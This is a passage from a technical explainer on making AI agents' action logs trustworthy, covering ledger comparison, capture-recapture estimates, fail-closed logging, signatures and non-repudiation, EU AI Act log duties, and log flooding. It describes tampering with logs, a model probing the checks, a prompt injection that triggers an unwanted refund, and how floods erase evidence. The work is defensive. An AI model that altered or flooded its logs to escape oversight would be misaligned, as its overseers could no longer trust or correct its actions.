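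The check raised no false alarms on the 84 logs, but rules too loose to catch anything would give the same result. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs, including these 84, with the ledger from a different run, and the check flagged all of them. With only 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

In an earlier test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the exemptions. The comparison found 109 alterations in 115 altered logs from runs with a DeepSeek model. But it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when the researchers used only the exemptions they had listed beforehand, and 1 after they added more. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy of it. A company that introduces such a comparison will probably need to tune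 it for each log format.

In an adversarial round, a model that knew the rules found one weakness in the checks, which a small repair closed.

The environment-side records also helped in a harder case, where the harness gave the model the same false result that it wrote in its log. On 14 runs, the researchers changed the output of any failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the false result too. The record of processes still had the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and raised no alarm on 14 runs without falsified output.

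If the shop's harness turned a rejected refund into an "ok" in the same way, only the payment ledger would disagree.

### Limits of a second writer

A second writer can record only what crosses its boundary. Dai and colleagues' environment record contains a program's exit code but not its output, so someone could still alter the content of the last tool result without detection. The record was also designed for programming and would reveal little about a payment.

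The harness must also be unable to bypass the logging proxy. The researchers ensured this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was that proxy. Many companies would find that difficult because their agents use dozens of outside services.

It also matters who runs the second writer. In these tests, one operator ran the harness, the proxy and the ledger, and the researchers assumed it was honest. A customer who distrusts the shop gains little from a second record on the shop's own server. The model provider may keep its own copies of the traffic, which can help. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs and found them byte-for-byte identical to the ledger. For refunds, the bank or payment company is a better source because it has its own legal reasons to keep accurate books.

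These tests covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Agents that work for days or hand tasks to other agents will produce messier records. Storage is a minor concern because the ledger only needs to be slightly larger than the logs it checks.

### Estimating what every log missed

Sometimes there is no complete second record, only several incomplete ones. Biologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of the marked fish turn up in a new catch. If most do, the lake holds few fish that were in neither catch.

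Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied this method, called capture-recapture, to agents. Suppose an agent's telemetry contains 60 actions, a comparison of the database before and after shows 50, and 40 actions appear in both. Then 20 are only in the telemetry and 10 only in the comparison. If the two records miss actions independently of each other, the number that both missed is about

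(20 × 10) / 40 = 5

The agent therefore took about 75 actions, of which 70 appear somewhere.

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly killed the programs that forward telemetry. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every log. The method gives a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time, and the range contained it in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical faults, most of which coincided with the test laptop going to sleep or running on battery. If those 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

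The accuracy of the range depends heavily on which records are used. With two telemetry logs and no database comparison, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the same 277 runs. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, so they matched even though both were incomplete.

The estimate can also fail without any visible sign. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss by a fifth for actions that the database comparison could not detect. The success rate fell to 19%, but the ranges hardly widened. An attacker who deletes selected entries would create this kind of loss, so the method is suitable for losses caused by unreliable software but not for deliberate deletion. It also estimates only how many actions are missing. The accountant might learn that about five refunds left no record, but not whether the refund for order 1042 was one of them.

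### Should an agent stop when its log is unavailable?

Preventing a gap is better than finding one later. If the harness can't write to its log, it can either block the action (failing closed) or proceed without a record (failing open).

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured what failing closed achieves in Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error and the agent's software refuses the call. An operator can instead choose to fail open, so that the software saves a "gap marker" to a local file and then runs the call.

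Shaw crashed, froze, slowed down, cut off or filled up parts of the system in 13 ways, while a separate client program kept its own list of every decision it received. Across 70 runs, the system returned 125,112 decisions, and all of them were in the chain. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk. In five runs with a database crash, the chain lost 7 decisions that the client had already received. It still passed verification every time, because the loss only made it shorter.

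Shaw built both the system and the test, ran everything on one laptop, and did not try a power failure. Each fault occurred in only five runs, so the test could have missed rare losses. The comparison between the two settings is more informative than the result of zero losses. It shows that the test could detect a loss, and that putting the steps in the right order doesn't prevent losses if the confirmation comes too early.

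Failing closed produces the opposite error, a record of an action that may never have happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 decisions were in the chain although the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two seconds that the agent's software would have waited. An entry that permits a refund therefore shows that the refund was allowed, not that it was paid. This is much easier to handle than a missing entry, because if the log shows that the harness was about to refund 40 euros but has no result, the accountant knows which order to look up in the payment ledger.

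Writing the entry took about 13 milliseconds, roughly 45% of the time for a decision, and one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second before answers became slow. A shop with 30 refunds a day would never notice the delay, but it would notice an outage, because Oathpost refuses nearly every request when the database is down. An attacker who can break or fill the log can therefore also stop the refunds.

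Official guidance lets organisations choose whether a system shuts down when audit logging fails. Control AU-5(4) in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has the system shut down fully or partly, or continue with limited functions. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, none of the catalogue's baselines, or standard sets of controls, requires AU-5(4). The accompanying guidance, which myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* reproduces, allows organisations to decide that a logging failure isn't severe enough for a complete shutdown.

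Whether an agent should continue when logging fails depends on the action. An agent that moves money, deletes data or changes access rights should stop, because a wrong action without a record usually does more harm than a delay. The customer with the broken goods can wait an hour for the 40 euros, or a person can make the refund by hand. Looking up an order's delivery date is harmless, so the agent can continue and leave a gap marker in the log. If delay is dangerous, as when an intruder is copying customer data and must be blocked, the agent should still act but write to a local file first, so that the beginning and end of the gap are known.

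Operators need to check their software's default settings. Oathpost is set to fail open by default, even for agents whose rules it is supposed to enforce. Shaw also cites a language model gateway whose first logging queue silently lost data in production. Its designers had decided that monitoring problems should never hold up traffic, which is reasonable for performance statistics but not for the only record of a payment.

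A harness that fails closed still can't stop a script that calls the payment system directly. The shop can prevent this by giving the payment credentials only to a gateway that its accounting firm runs. The gateway would save its own log entry to disk before sending each refund. Nobody at the shop could then make a refund without leaving a record, and the accounting firm would have a second record of each refund to compare with the harness's log.

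## Non-repudiation and accountability: what a signed record proves

Suppose the shop now has a complete log, copies at its accounting firm, outside timestamps and a signature on every entry. The entry for order 1042 records a refund of 40 euros, and its signature verifies. The customer can still deny receiving the money, and a supervisor can deny approving the refund.

Non-repudiation is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action to a third party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives much the same definition but also covers denials of having authorised an action. The international standard ISO/IEC 13888 describes non-repudiation as a service that generates, collects, keeps and checks evidence about a claimed event, to resolve disputes over whether it took place. In NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls, control AU-10 requires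 irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions, which each organisation chooses. A support agent is clearly a process acting for somebody, but "irrefutable" is too strong, because every signature rests on assumptions that a party can dispute.

Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with non-repudiation:

| Property | Question about the refund | What answers it |
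|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Is the program sending this entry really the shop's harness? | A password, key or certificate that the receiver checks at the time |
| Integrity | Is 40 euros still the amount that the harness wrote? | A hash or tag that the forger could not replace |
| Non-repudiation | If the supervisor denies approving the refund, can the shop convince a judge? | Evidence that only the supervisor could have produced |
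| Accountability | Who has to explain the refund, and pay if it was wrong? | A person or company with that duty, and somebody able to enforce it |

Accountability is the broadest of these. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says it requires identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, possible consequences, and records that make actions and reasons traceable. In the paper's example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. A signed transcript would show what the assistant wrote, but the bank would also need to find out which version of the model was running, who approved it for customers, and whether anybody authorised emergency changes. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers logged as separate events instead of left in email threads.

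Accountability doesn't always require a signature. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that its model had sent a false homicide tip, so nobody had to prove it.

### Identity, content and position

Keita and Homan (2026) define nonrepudiation for agents in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a paper mostly about scientific fraud. They want researchers to back their published numbers with signed records of the computation, and they extend this idea to agents under the name "agent nonrepudiation".

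Somebody first fixes a designation *D*, a rule that selects the actions the log must account for, such as tool calls and file writes. For every action *x*ₖ that *D* selects, the log must then contain an entry that binds together

- the identity *α*ₖ of the agent that performed the action,
- its content (*ι*ₖ, *ω*ₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and
- its position in the order of the session.

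After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, should be able to deny or alter any of these without the verifier rejecting the log and locating the bad entry.

For the refund, the entry would bind the agent `support-1`, the call with order 1042 and 40 euros, the answer "ok, transaction 90417", and the call's position in the session. The position can matter as much as the amount, because if the agent looked up the order only after paying, someone who could reorder the log could hide the mistake.

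The definition also covers several agents working at once. Each entry names the agent that acted and, for a sub-agent, the agent that owns it, so nobody can attribute one agent's refund to another without being detected. The definition also requires completeness "by construction", meaning that no selected action can take effect before its entry is in the log. Instructing the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement.

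This definition is demanding, and Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, meets it only under favourable assumptions. An outside service signs the designation at the start of a session. A hook at the agent's tool boundary then adds each action to a hash chain before the action takes effect, and the service signs the end of the chain. The service keeps the signing key away from the operator. It receives only hashes, which is good for privacy but presumably means it would also sign the hash of an invented refund. Keita and Homan also concede that such software cannot withstand somebody who controls the operating system, as the operator of an agent usually does.

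Their formula for experiments has the same limit. Let *R* be the record of what the observing software witnessed, and *R*\* a record that an adversary presents with a signature *σ*\*. Then

Pr[Verify(*R*\*, *σ*\*) = 1 and *R*\* ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*(signature) + *ε*(hash)

The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so in practice the adversary cannot swap *R* for another record. The formula puts no limit on the chance that *R* was false from the start because somebody fed the observer false data.

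### From "this signature verifies" to "this party did this"

Designers of agent systems often treat a valid signature as conclusive. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls an action signed with an agent's private key "an incorruptible proof". *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents of different companies, concludes more cautiously that the named agent performed the recorded action if the signature is valid, the agent's identity document chains back to a well-known root key, and the software holding the key was not compromised.

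The mathematics establishes less: somebody with access to the private key signed exactly the message *m*. To get from there to "the supervisor approved a refund of 40 euros for order 1042", a judge has to accept four more premises:

1. Only the supervisor could use the key.
2. The message *m* includes the order and the amount.
3. The key was valid when the supervisor signed.
4. The supervisor could have refused to sign.

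Sole control is the premise that fails most easily for agents. In *InterSAGE*, a component called the kernel holds the agent's key, and the agent's program must request each signature from it. This prevents the program from leaking the key. But if a customer's complaint contains a planted instruction to issue a refund and the agent obeys it, the agent will request a signature for the unwanted refund and get one. The key stays in the kernel throughout, and no component is compromised. Strictly speaking, the agent did perform the action, but knowing that does little to help the shop decide who is to blame.

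Stolen keys also matter more in disputes than their rarity suggests, because a judge sees only the disputed refunds. Suppose a million refunds carry the shop's signature, and a thief with the shop's key signed 20 of them. A signed refund picked at random is almost certainly genuine. But if people dispute 200 refunds, including all 20 of the thief's, then one disputed refund in ten is the thief's work.

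Fernandez's system stores people's signed decisions about halted agents. Its "Non-Repudiability" theorem states that once a registered person has signed a decision about a halt, no efficient adversary can produce a different decision about the same halt that verifies under that person's key, except with negligible probability. The proof considers an adversary who attaches the old signature to a new decision, which would indeed require breaking the signature scheme.

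The signature protects the supervisor from an outsider who wants to change "stop" to "continue". It does not prevent the supervisor from signing both decisions, or a thief from signing with a stolen key. The theorem therefore proves something closer to integrity than to non-repudiation. The supervisor's denial fails only if the judge believes that nobody else had the key, and no theorem about signatures can establish that.

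### Covered, valid and voluntary

The second premise depends on which bytes the signer signed. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NABAOS, a system that attaches a cryptographic tag to each tool receipt. The tag covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. It doesn't cover the receipt's other fields, which are the number of results and any extracted facts, such as the sender of an email. Somebody could therefore change "3 results" to "30 results" and the tag would still verify. A checker could catch this by counting the results in the original output, if anybody kept it.

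*Epistemic Guard* (2026) does better here because its signed receipts include the arguments themselves, a hash of the output, and separate flags for whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded. For the refund, a judge could read "order 1042, 40 euros" directly from the signed text.

Most problems with the third premise involve timing. A signature made with a stolen key verifies just as well as one made by the key's owner. Suppose the supervisor reports the theft on 15 November. Signatures from before the theft should still count and later ones should not, but the date inside a signed approval comes from the signer's own machine, so a thief can backdate an approval to 12 November.

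Dishonest owners can exploit the same doubt. A supervisor who regrets an approval could report the key stolen and say that the thief backdated the signature. An outside timestamp on the signed approval prevents this, because a token from 12 November shows that the signature existed three days before the report. But if the key may have been stolen before 12 November, the timestamp doesn't settle whether the supervisor or the thief signed.

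The fourth premise gets less attention than the others. A signature is evidence of a commitment only if the signer could have withheld it. A harness that signs every tool call automatically doesn't evaluate any of them, so its signature on the refund shows little more than that the call passed through it. A person's recorded approval is similarly weak evidence if the dialog approves the request automatically after 30 seconds. A payment company's signature is stronger evidence because the company checks the account first and rejects some requests.

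As a related safeguard, the public API of *Epistemic Guard* has no function for signing a model's prose or untrusted text from a tool, so a model that writes "your supervisor has approved this" cannot get a receipt for that sentence. However, a false `approved_by` field in a tool call's arguments would still end up in a signed receipt.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions. According to the paper, a signature shows that the company committed itself to the entry's accuracy, not that the action happened. That commitment is still useful, because a company that signed an entry for 40 euros in November will have trouble arguing in March that the amount was 400.

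### Why a shared key fails in court

A message authentication code cannot provide non-repudiation between two parties who share its key. Suppose the shop and its accounting firm both hold *k*. In court, the shop presents an entry for 40 euros with the tag MAC(*k*, "40"), and the firm presents one for 400 with the tag MAC(*k*, "400"). The judge recomputes both tags with *k* and finds both correct. Either party could have made either entry, so the tags don't help the judge decide between them.

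The NABAOS receipts use such a code, HMAC-SHA256. The program that runs the agent holds the key and the language model does not, so the model can't invent a receipt for an email search that never ran. The design is meant to detect such inventions, and it does this well. But the paper calls the receipts "cryptographically signed", which could mislead a buyer into expecting proof against the operator, who has the key and can produce a receipt for anything.

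A shared-key authentication code can support non-repudiation in two ways. A trusted third party can hold the keys and vouch for the evidence, as in the methods covered by the second part of ISO/IEC 13888. Alternatively, a hardware module can hold the key and let the auditor check tags without being able to make them. Either way, the court has to trust the third party or the module, because the same key makes and checks tags, so a valid tag alone doesn't prove who made it.

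A real signature can have a similar weakness if only its maker can check it. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for signed tool calls on four vendors' model platforms and found some form of signing at two. Anthropic signs the reasoning text that Claude generates, so its service can recognise the text as Claude's when a customer's program sends it back. OpenAI checks that a tool call has the right structure but does not sign it, and Amazon's Bedrock service logs calls without signing each one. *Beyond Training* defines this kind of signature as one that the provider can authenticate but third parties cannot verify. In the refund example, neither the shop nor the customer can therefore show a judge the model's tool call with the provider's signature on it.

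### Whom a signature binds

A signature is mostly useful as evidence against the signer. If a shop signs the entry "refunded 40 euros" and later claims it paid nothing, the customer can produce the signed entry. The entry doesn't help the shop much if the customer says no money came, because it is only the shop's own claim.

| Candidate | What a signature would show | Can this party be held to it? |
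|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing, since models normally hold no keys | No, a model has no money and no legal duties |
| Harness | That this program, or somebody with its key, wrote the entry | Only through the company that runs it |
| Operator, here the shop | That the shop committed itself to the entry | Yes |
| User, here the customer or a supervisor | That this person's key or account approved the text | Yes, if nobody else could use it |
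| Payment company | That it booked a transfer of 40 euros | Yes |

Most current receipt schemes bind the operator. Figuera compared several. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipt. In a commercial product from Attested Intelligence, a proxy on the operator's side signs a receipt for every MCP tool call. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the request should sign instead. For order 1042, the payment company would sign, and the shop needs that receipt to dispute a customer's claim that no money came.

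The customer has usually signed nothing. The log entry's `user_identity` field contains `customer-588`, but this only means that the shop's login system recognised that account. In a dispute over who asked for the refund, the entry is the shop's own claim about the customer.

Some designs try to tie every agent to a person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer for agents in China, in which a credential connects the agent's public key to its owner's digital identity. A counterparty with a signed message can then trace the action to the agent and the agent to the owner. The paper admits that harm outside its signed messages and verified calls needs conventional evidence. It also claims that nobody can attribute an action to an innocent owner if the agent's key never signed it. This protects owners unless someone steals the key, in which case the thief's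 signatures will make the owner look guilty.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* discusses HDP, a protocol for chains of agents. The system records a person's authorisation at the start of a session, and every agent that passes the task on adds a signed step. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the chain offline. Suppose the supervisor authorises the support agent to settle the complaint about order 1042 for up to 100 euros. The support agent hands the payment to a second agent, which refunds 100 euros for goods that cost 40. Every signature in the chain is valid, even though the refund is more than the goods cost.

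*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term key-holder non-repudiation for what such a chain provides, and distinguishes it from intent non-repudiation, which would show that a person understood and wanted this specific result. Models choose the steps between the instruction and the payment by probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic record. The paper argues that more cryptography cannot solve this problem. It suggests either asking a person before consequential actions or proving formally that the action lies within the original instruction. A formal proof would not have saved the shop 60 euros, because the instruction was too loose and its limit allowed a refund of 100.

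### Why an approval must name the arguments

A signature proves approval only of the details included in the signed text. If the supervisor signs `{"tool": "refund", "approved": true}`, the signature could apply to a refund of any amount. A compromised harness could show the supervisor a refund of 40 euros, collect the signature and send a refund of 400 euros, and the change would not be detectable from the signed text.

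A safer procedure for a large refund goes like this:

1. The harness fixes the arguments and puts them into canonical form, so that everybody computes the same hash.
2. An approval server outside the harness's control receives these arguments and displays the order and the amount to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor signs in and approves. The server issues a signed grant with the hash of the arguments, the correlation identifier and an expiry time.
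4. The gateway in front of the payment system hashes the arguments of the actual request. It blocks the refund if the hash differs, if the grant has expired, or if it has already used this grant.

Each part of the grant prevents a different misuse. The hash stops the harness from changing the amount. The identifier and the check for earlier use stop it from using one approval for two refunds of 400 euros. The expiry time prevents an old approval from being used after the shop has settled the complaint in another way.

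Zhao's argument about two histories with the same records applies here too. If the policy requires a person to approve the amount but the independent records omit the amount, an auditor who won't risk a wrong verdict can't confirm that the shop followed the policy.

Fernandez's scheme correctly has the person sign the decision together with the state in which the agent halted, so nobody can reuse a "continue" signed for a harmless halt to resume the agent after a dangerous one.

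One grant can name the arguments for many actions, so users do not need to click separately for each one. For example, a grant can cover 30 refunds if it lists each order and amount. Zhao favours scoped batches like this because people who have to confirm every action may stop reading.

### Four emails in March

Zhao works through a hypothetical case that combines most of these problems. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as stated, because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or a list of records.

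Zhao rewrites it as the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a permission grant from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

Three separate systems keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, which it signs and chains. The authorization server logs grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

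An auditor who looks only at the agent's configuration finds an approval step, and also finds that the agent may email any domain although its task involves one outside lawyer. That is worth a complaint to the firm, but it leaves the claim about March open, since a configuration contains no emails. The four emails come out as follows:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
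|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered, with a matching hash | Complied |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | No grant, and the log is complete | Delivered to an outside address | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant and no correlation identifier | The log for that hour is lost | Does not record grants | Undecidable |
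| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's entry is from 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15. The recipient and the hash agree in all three records. The agent's signature adds little to this finding, because the server's log would have shown if the agent had invented the approval, and the gateway's hash would have shown if it had swapped the attachment.

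The confirmation logged for tx-23 doesn't meet the policy's requirements, although most people would probably call tx-23 approved as well. The agent's log contains a timestamped confirmation under the account of a user named Alvarez, and the email went to a press address. But the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, so it shows only that the interface logged a click under Alvarez's account. Under a current IETF draft on agent authorisation, such confirmations likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization" until they are bound to a grant from the server. Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out, and the finding doesn't suggest otherwise.

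This email alone contradicts the firm's claim about March, provided the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant.

As explained in the discussion of correlation identifiers, no one can establish a violation in tx-31 because the log behind it is lost. Zhao reports the loss as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the email. That separation is logically correct, but if a "violated" verdict brings a fine and an "undecidable" one brings no penalty, a firm with something to hide is better off losing the log.

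The economists Gans and Holden model this problem in an October 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper and find that audits deter misconduct only if the evidence survives. More frequent audits will therefore do little to deter an operator who can easily make records disappear. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record does not show what happened. Usually the party that had custody of the record should bear it, since that party could have kept a second copy.

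The fourth email is the unlogged one from the discussion of completeness. No grant covers it, but P-7 applies only to emails the agent sent, so an auditor who doesn't know who used the agent's account can't call it a violation. To fix this, Zhao proposes that the gateway record which client sent each message.

Even tx-19 rests on the assumption, made by Zhao's model, that an approval under a signed-in account is the account holder's own. This is the same premise of sole control, applied to an account instead of a key. If a colleague had used Alvarez's unlocked computer, all three records would look the same and the email would still pass.

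### What the approver understood

None of these records shows what the approver was thinking. A grant with the correct recipient and hash could come from someone who read the attachment, someone who misread it, or someone who clicked only to dismiss the window.

The approval server can help narrow this down by storing exactly what it displayed and how long the window was open. If a supervisor approved 200 refunds at two seconds each, nobody will believe that they compared each amount with the order. A window left open for a minute is much weaker evidence that the supervisor did compare them, because they may have been on the phone.

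Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logging must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article does not require signatures, hash chains or any other tamper evidence, so a plain text file that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording.

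Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require logs to identify anyone else, such as the person who approves a refund.

These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The regulation does not change Article 12, or Articles 19 and 26 on keeping logs.

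It exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

An agent that handles refunds in an online shop is probably not high-risk, so these articles may never apply to the shop. Its ordinary duties to keep accounts and prove payments will matter more.

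Two standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves out, and neither was final by late September 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was out for a vote until February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the text had reached the final-draft stage, and according to Zhao, it entered its current approval step on 28 August. The European standards bodies sent out its counterpart, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May and listed it as "under approval" in September. It is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

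Neither standard's final text has appeared, so it is not yet known whether either will require tamper evidence or signatures. Zhao, who surveyed current guidance on agent logs, could not obtain the two drafts. The IETF draft mentioned above contains the clearest requirement, that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". But an Internet-Draft creates no legal duty, and tamper evidence is weaker than non-repudiation because it does not require anyone to sign the record.

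The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. Article 26(6), which appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*, applies to deployers, the organisations that use one. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

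Six months is short for a dispute about money. If the rule applied to the shop, the minimum retention period for the refund entry of 12 November 2026 would end on 12 May 2027, and a customer who went to court in June might find that the shop had lawfully deleted the entry. A shop that wants to use its signatures as evidence should keep the entry for as long as somebody can still sue over it. It also has to keep the public key, the timestamp token and the record of when it revoked any keys, because without them nobody could tell in June whether the key was valid in November.

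## How much to record: log flooding and reconnaissance

A shop that logs every argument, result and refusal has better evidence for a dispute over order 1042, but its log is also easier to fill up and more useful to an attacker who steals it. Log flooding means producing so many entries that the system drops or overwrites evidence, the operator can't afford to store it, or reviewers overlook it. Reconnaissance through logs means reading them to learn secrets, system structure or defences for a later attack.

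Excessive logging can help hide an attacker's activity and clutter the audit trail, according to *CWE-779*, MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as low. Radical Notion's *CWE-779*, a tally of published vulnerabilities, lists only 26 cases, 10 of them from 2026. One is in Klarna Checkout for WooCommerce, a payment plugin for online shops, where excessive logging could take the site down. The true number is probably higher, because many operators would treat a full disk as a maintenance problem and not report it as a vulnerability.

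### Attacks and accidents

Agents make log flooding easy because one message can cause many tool calls. If a customer asks the support agent to look up every order from 1 to 1042 and the agent does so, the harness writes 2,084 entries, two for each call.

Floods can also start by accident, typically when a tool fails and the agent keeps retrying. Kodathala rebuilt 11 incidents from an earlier study of misbehaving agents and tested six models on them. One model made the dangerous call in the infinite-loop scenario, and none did in the storage-filling scenario.

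A single looping agent is fairly harmless if its entries are small. At one call per second and two entries of 1 KB each, it would take 58 days to fill 10 GB. The log fills much faster if the harness records the whole conversation with every model request. If each request adds 1 KB to the conversation, and the harness trims the conversation once it reaches 1 MB, the first 1,000 requests produce about 0.5 GB of logs and every later request adds another 1 MB. At the same rate of one per second, the 10 GB are full after about 10,500 requests, or just under three hours. The harness can avoid this by logging each message once and referring to it by an identifier.

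Accidental floods are easier to clean up than deliberate ones because their entries are nearly identical, while an attacker can vary the text each time. But operators should check which tool a loop called before dismissing it as noise, because each repeated call to a tool like `refund` may have paid out another 40 euros.

### How a flood destroys evidence

Most logs have a fixed amount of space. When a file is full, the logging software starts a new one and eventually deletes the oldest, which is called rotation. With storage *S*, entries of size *b* and *r* entries per second, a flood replaces the whole log in

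*T* = *S* / (*r* × *b*)

For 10 GB of space, 1 KB entries and 5,000 entries per second, this gives 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. At the shop's normal rate of 60 refund entries a day, the same space would last 456 years. An attacker who starts the flood at 14:04 can get rid of the 14:03 refund entry by 14:38 without any write access to the log. The remaining entries still form a valid hash chain, and the missing beginning looks like routine rotation.

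Without rotation, the disk fills up. CyberDefenders' *Log Rotation* notes that the service writing the log then usually fails and logging stops, often during the scan or crash loop that an investigator would want to see. An attacker would therefore flood the log before stealing data, so that the theft goes unrecorded, rather than afterwards, as with a log that overwrites old entries.

In *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Kent and Souppaya (2006) compare the usual settings for what happens when a log is full. They consider stopping logging while the system keeps running generally unacceptable. Overwriting the oldest entries is often acceptable for less important logs, particularly if the significant entries already exist elsewhere. Where logging is critical, the program that produces the entries may have to shut down. The guide is twenty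 years old but formally still current, since NIST's *Log Management* lists a revision from October 2023 as a draft.

ATO Pathways' *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) Security Requirements Guide* requires an IDPS to overwrite its oldest records when storage runs out. That makes sense for a sensor that has to keep monitoring, but it would be a bad rule for a log that holds the only record of a refund.

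A flood can also cause entries to be lost before they reach storage. Suppose the harness queues up to 10,000 entries and the log server accepts 1,000 per second. A flood of 5,000 per second fills the queue in 2.5 seconds, and from then on the harness drops four entries out of five. If it drops them at random, there is a 64% chance that it loses both of the refund's entries. Kent and Souppaya describe a similar weakness in syslog, a common protocol for sending log messages. Most versions at the time used a transport that does not confirm delivery and accepted messages from any machine, so outsiders could flood the server with invented entries.

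Companies that rent a logging service often set a daily quota to limit the bill. A flood that starts at midnight would use up a quota of 10 GB by 00:33, and the service might then reject all new entries until the next day, including the record of the refund at 14:03. Without a quota, the service would accept all 432 GB that the flood produces each day, which would cost $216 at an assumed price of 50 cents per gigabyte. The operator may respond by switching off detailed logging.

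Finally, a flood may keep anyone from reading the important entry, even if no entries are lost. If an attacker triggers 10,000 refused refunds and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes 83 hours. Kent and Souppaya observe that, even without a flood, many administrators find log analysis boring and give it low priority.

### Controls and their costs

Limiting the size of each field is the simplest control. When Eye Security tested OpenClaw, it found header values of almost 14,800 characters in the log, and entries of 15 KB would cut the 33 minutes to just over two. The shop could log the first 2,000 characters of a complaint with its full length and a hash, and keep the complete text in separate storage with its own limit. But an attacker can put the important part after character 2,000 and then flood the separate storage. Rejecting long complaints avoids this, but it also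 blocks honest customers who write long ones.

Rate limits cap the number of calls in a given period. Kodathala's gateway counts calls to each tool for a whole workspace, so one busy caller could use up everyone's allowance. A limit per caller is fairer, although an attacker can get around it by using many accounts. The gateway also leaves refused calls out of the count, so that attackers can't use up the allowance with requests that were bound to fail. But it logs every refusal, so refusals need a separate limit to stop attackers from flooding the log with them.

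Counted summaries replace repeated entries with one entry and a count. MITRE gives the example of syslog's "last message repeated X times", and Kent and Souppaya describe turning a thousand entries about a network scan into one. For an audit log, the summary should include the first entry in full, the times of the first and last repetition, and the callers involved. An attacker can prevent entries from matching by changing one character in each request. Grouping entries by tool, caller and outcome solves this but loses their individual texts. Successful refunds should never go into a summary, because each has its own transaction number, which the accountant may need.

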